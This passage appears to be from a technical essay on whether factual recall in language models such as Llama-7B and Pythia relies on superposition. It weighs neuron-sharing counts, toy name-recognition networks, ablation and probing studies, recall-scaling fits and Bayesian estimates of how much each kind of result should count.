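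It would be hard to notice facts sharing neurons on this scale. If a million facts each had 100 neurons chosen at random from Llama-7B, 97 per cent of pairs of facts would share no neurons. Yet each fact would share at least one neuron with about 28,000 others. A researcher who compared one fact with 50 unrelated facts would expect only one or two to overlap with it, usually by a single neuron.

### Sharing that is not superposition

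Neurons that serve many facts may represent something the facts have in common. For example, a neuron that promotes the names of countries helps with many answers but has one meaning. Olah calls this reuse composition. In BERT, Dai and colleagues found that pairs of facts with the same relation shared far more neurons than other pairs did, which is what reuse would produce.

Reuse also weakens the second argument, because a model can know more facts than it has neurons without needing more features than neurons. Suppose a model knows 30 things about each of 50,000 people and places. That makes 1.5 million facts, over four times the number of MLP neurons in Llama-7B. But the model could represent them with 50,000 features for the people and places and 30 for the kinds of question. One neuron for each person or place could add everything the model knows about it, and later components could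 select what the question asks for.

A defender of superposition can answer, as Elhage and colleagues do, that the people alone may outnumber the neurons.

Small networks that recognise names show another way to store many facts without superposition. The network has to decide whether a first name and a last name belong to the same famous person. Eight people need only six neurons if each neuron covers four people and each person activates three neurons. A neuron is active only when both names are on its list:

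activation = ReLU(first name on the list + last name on the list − 1)

The network accepts a name only if three neurons are active. "Peyton Manning" activates three, while a mixture such as "Peyton Ruth" activates at most two. This is superposition because no neuron represents just one person, and the sets of neurons for different people overlap. Twelve neurons are enough for 64 people this way.

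A different scheme needs just two neurons. Each first name gets its own number, and the matching last name gets the same number with a minus sign:

| Name | Sum | First neuron: ReLU(sum) | Second neuron: ReLU(−sum) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tim Duncan | 4 − 4 = 0 | 0 | 0 | Famous |
| George Brett | 7 − 7 = 0 | 0 | 0 | Famous |
| George Duncan | 7 − 4 = 3 | 3 | 0 | Not famous |
| Tim Brett | 4 − 7 = −3 | 0 | 3 | Not famous |

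These two neurons work for any number of people, as long as no two share a name. They represent only whether the names match, so the network can, without superposition, store more facts than it has neurons. Counting carriers by activation times gradient would give zero for "Tim Duncan", because both activations are zero.

When researchers trained a six-neuron network on this task, it mixed the two schemes. A couple of neurons increased the output for valid names, as in the first scheme, and others formed pairs that decreased it for mismatches, as in the second. Training can therefore produce superposition for only part of a task. The two-neuron scheme wouldn't be enough for a language model, though, because it doesn't preserve which person the name belongs to, and the model may need that information to recall the person's sport.

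### Counting facts per neuron

The direct way to find the column is to reverse the count and ask how many facts each neuron serves. Yu and Ananiadou did a version of this. For each of their six types of answer, they counted the neurons that ranked in the top 300 for more than half of the sentences:

| Type of answer | Shared value neurons, Llama-7B | Shared query neurons, Llama-7B |
|---|---|---|
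| Language | 13 | 1 |
| Capital | 18 | 1 |
| Country | 21 | 1 |
| Colour | 23 | 9 |
| Number | 84 | 39 |
| Month | 95 | 44 |
| Average share of the 300 | 14.1% | 5.2% |

In GPT-2-large, the averages were higher, at 27.6 per cent for value neurons and 15.7 per cent for query neurons.

The remaining neurons may also be shared, despite these low percentages. A neuron could rank in the top 300 for 40 per cent of the sentences about capitals, or for twenty unrelated facts, without being counted as shared. The neurons that are counted don't show superposition, because all the sentences in each group have the same type of answer. Sentences about months, which have only twelve possible answers, share the most neurons, as one would expect if those neurons promote the names of months in general.

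In *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared twelve relations in two Llama 2 models. For each relation, they selected the 3,000 neurons whose outputs best distinguished prompts about that relation from other prompts. The sets for "mother" and "father" had 2,053 neurons in common, but the prompts for these two relations shared many of their subjects. The prompts for a person's occupation and an athlete's playing position had almost no subjects in common, and the sets for these relations shared 297 neurons, compared with about 11 for two random sets.

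They then set each relation's neurons to zero and tested each model on 50 new facts per relation. Accuracy fell for most relations, while zeroing 3,000 random neurons had little effect. Zeroing one relation's neurons sometimes lowered accuracy on other relations too. In both models, zeroing the neurons for the constellation a star belongs to harmed answers about the continent a landmark is on.

This comes closer to a test of superposition because the two relations seem to have little in common. But Liu and colleagues suggest that both may use a general notion of location, in which case the overlap would again be reuse. The pattern of damage also differed between the two models, and sets that overlapped heavily did not always affect each other strongly.

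Zeroing one relation's neurons sometimes improved the answers for another relation, an effect Liu and colleagues call interference. Superposition could cause this, since removing one feature's neurons would also remove the noise they add to other features. Zeroing neurons that promote a competing answer could have the same effect. Liu and colleagues also count every number in an MLP layer's output as a neuron, which is an unusually broad definition. The axes of that output are arbitrary, so overlap along them is hard to interpret.

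*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) gives the clearest example of unrelated items sharing neurons in a language model. The researchers trained probes to detect properties of the text from only a few neurons, in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained one group of probes to detect 21 compound words, such as "social security", whose meaning differs from that of their parts.

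"Finding Neurons in a Haystack" describes three neurons in one layer that are usually active for "social security" but not for "social" or "security" in other phrases. Each neuron is also active for many unrelated phrases, sometimes more strongly. But those phrases differ from neuron to neuron, so the sum of the three activations is enough to separate "social security" almost perfectly from everything else.

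The same study found neurons that seem to have only one function. One is active in French text and another in code written in Go. Setting such a neuron to zero made the model worse at predicting that kind of text and left other kinds nearly unaffected. Removing the French neuron raised the loss on French text by 8 per cent in the smallest model and by 0.2 per cent in the largest. Gurnee and colleagues caution that they can't prove these neurons have a single meaning, because a neuron might also respond to something too rare to show up in the sample.

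The neurons' location in the model may matter as much as their number. Gurnee and colleagues infer from the sizes of the weights and biases that the first quarter of the MLP layers uses much more superposition than the rest. In Pythia 2.8B, the layers that look up an athlete's sport fall within that first quarter. The value neurons that Yu and Ananiadou counted are in much later layers. If other models follow the same pattern, small counts of value neurons come from the part of the network that uses less superposition.

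These results still leave reuse as a possible explanation in many cases. Suppose a probe needs three neurons to detect living female footballers. They might be polysemantic, or they might represent "living", "female" and "plays football". Gurnee and colleagues point out that accuracy alone can't distinguish these possibilities. Checking which neurons are active together helps when a category is a union, such as athletes in different sports, because each athlete should activate only the neuron for their sport. It doesn't help with living female footballers, because they should activate all three neurons in either case.

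The researchers also have to decide what counts as unrelated, such as whether "goal" is unrelated to baseball when the baseball neuron responds to it. Gurnee and colleagues probed for athletes, and several of the neurons they found respond to words about a sport in general. Their "hockey" neuron appears to be a neuron for Canada.

### Does the scaling of recall show interference?

If superposition causes interference, it should limit what a model can recall. Smith and colleagues tested recall by asking 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. They scored each reference from 0 to 1 for whether it was real and relevant, and fitted a formula to the results of 16 of the models:

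quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ)

P is the number of parameters, S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and σ is a function that keeps the result between 0 and 1. The fit gave α = 1.48 and β = 0.46. Making the model ten times as large therefore has the same effect as choosing a topic with about 1,650 times as many works.

The formula comes from an account of superposition. Smith and colleagues assume that facts are nearly random directions in a space of n dimensions, so two facts typically overlap by about 1/√n. A model recalls a fact if the fact's signal is stronger than the interference from this overlap. The signal grows with how often the fact appears in training, and n grows with the size of the model. The logarithm of the ratio of signal to interference is a sum like the one in the formula.

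The formula explains 60 per cent of the variation in quality. Model size alone explains 42 per cent and the topic adds 18. But the experiment did not measure directions or overlaps, so interference remains an untested assumption. Smith and colleagues describe the account as motivation for the formula "rather than a derivation" and say that other formulas might fit the data too.

A model with no superposition could produce much the same pattern. Suppose every fact has its own neurons and training stores the most common facts first until the neurons run out. A larger model would store more facts, including rarer ones, and every model would do better on common topics. Smith and colleagues found that the papers Llama 3.1 8B recalled correctly had a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405B version. We would expect this difference whether or not the models use superposition.

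Researchers could distinguish exclusive neurons from interference by training models of the same size on different numbers of facts while keeping the frequency of each fact constant. Adding facts would make a model with exclusive neurons lose some facts and keep the others intact, whereas interference should make recall of all the facts less reliable. The references show intermediate cases, in which a model recalls a real paper but gets the year or journal wrong. However, a model with exclusive neurons might also make these errors if it stored the title and the year separately and lost only one of them.

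Smith and colleagues also cite measurements from four model families in which the overlaps between vectors shrink as the models get wider, as superposition predicts. Shi and colleagues note that this analysis treats tokens as the features and examines only the final matrix, which produces the logits. It does not measure the intermediate layers, which contain the MLP neurons.

### What would count as direct evidence

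By the definition that Shi and colleagues adopt, two features that use the same neurons aren't in superposition unless their directions overlap. Suppose two features have these directions in a pair of neurons:

a = (1/√2, 1/√2), b = (1/√2, −1/√2)

Both features use both neurons, and setting the first neuron to zero halves the reading for each of them. But a · b = 0, so neither feature disturbs the other when all the neurons are working. Damage to two unrelated facts would therefore show that they share neurons without showing superposition. A convincing case would combine three kinds of evidence:

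- **Overlapping directions.** Researchers would recover more features from a layer than it has neurons, each to a stated accuracy and with a single decoder. The toy network handles two features per neuron. In Llama-7B, the same test would require more than 11,008 features from one MLP layer. A large SAE dictionary doesn't meet this standard by itself, because its entries may split one feature into several.
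- **Measured interference.** Activating the pattern for one fact should change the reading for an unrelated fact by the amount that their dot product predicts.
- **Selective damage.** Ablating the neurons that two unrelated facts share should harm both and leave a third fact, which doesn't use those neurons, intact.

The last test is difficult in practice. If two facts share one neuron out of 100, removing it may have too small an effect to measure. Pairs that share many neurons would give a clearer result, but those facts are also the most likely to be related, which would make reuse the better explanation.

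Existing studies cover only parts of this list. The "social security" neurons show overlapping sets, but Gurnee and colleagues did not ablate them. Liu and colleagues measured damage for relations instead of individual facts. The effects for nine facts about Michael Jordan were nearly uncorrelated, which shows that facts about one person can depend on different neurons, but that experiment did not include unrelated facts.

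Being able to read a feature from a layer with a probe is also weak evidence that the model uses it. Shi and colleagues describe a result in which random one-layer networks already contain, for every pair of inputs, a readable signal of whether both are active. They grade claims on six levels. The lowest is that a feature is present, and the highest is that an account of it predicts the results of new interventions. A successful probe supports only the lower levels.

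An earlier version of the toy network shows why these checks matter. It had fewer neurons than functions to compute, yet it performed better than a network that computed half of the functions perfectly. Its designers took this as evidence of superposition. Other researchers then found that an extra connection had slightly changed the task, and the advantage disappeared when they corrected for that change.

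### How far a count should change one's mind

One can estimate how much each result should matter by asking how likely it would be with and without superposition. Suppose someone is 70 per cent confident that factual recall relies heavily on superposition. With the following assumed likelihoods, Bayes' rule gives:

| Result | Likelihood if recall relies on superposition | Likelihood if it does not | Confidence after the result |
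|---|---|---|---|
| A few hundred neurons are sufficient and necessary for a fact | 70% | 80% | 67% |
| No small set of neurons is enough | 30% | 20% | 78% |
| Thousands of unrelated facts have almost entirely separate neurons | 2% | 30% | 13% |
| Unrelated facts interfere as their overlap predicts | 50% | 5% | 96% |

Other people would choose different likelihoods, but the first two rows should change anyone's view of superposition much less than the last two. A small count is only slightly more likely without superposition than with it, because sparse superposition also produces small counts. A large count could come from dense superposition, redundancy, or many neurons that each have one clear function. The same applies to attention heads, since finding that ten heads matter for one answer doesn't show what else those heads do.

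A count over many facts would be more informative than a count for one. Suppose researchers find that each of 3,000 unrelated facts depends on 100 MLP neurons in Llama-7B, and they count the distinct neurons across all the facts. If no two facts shared a neuron, the total would be 300,000. If each fact's neurons were in effect chosen at random, overlap would reduce the total to about 202,000, which would favour superposition. A total of 20,000 would mean that the facts depend heavily on a small group of neurons, and researchers would then have to find out whether those neurons have general functions or respond to unrelated things.
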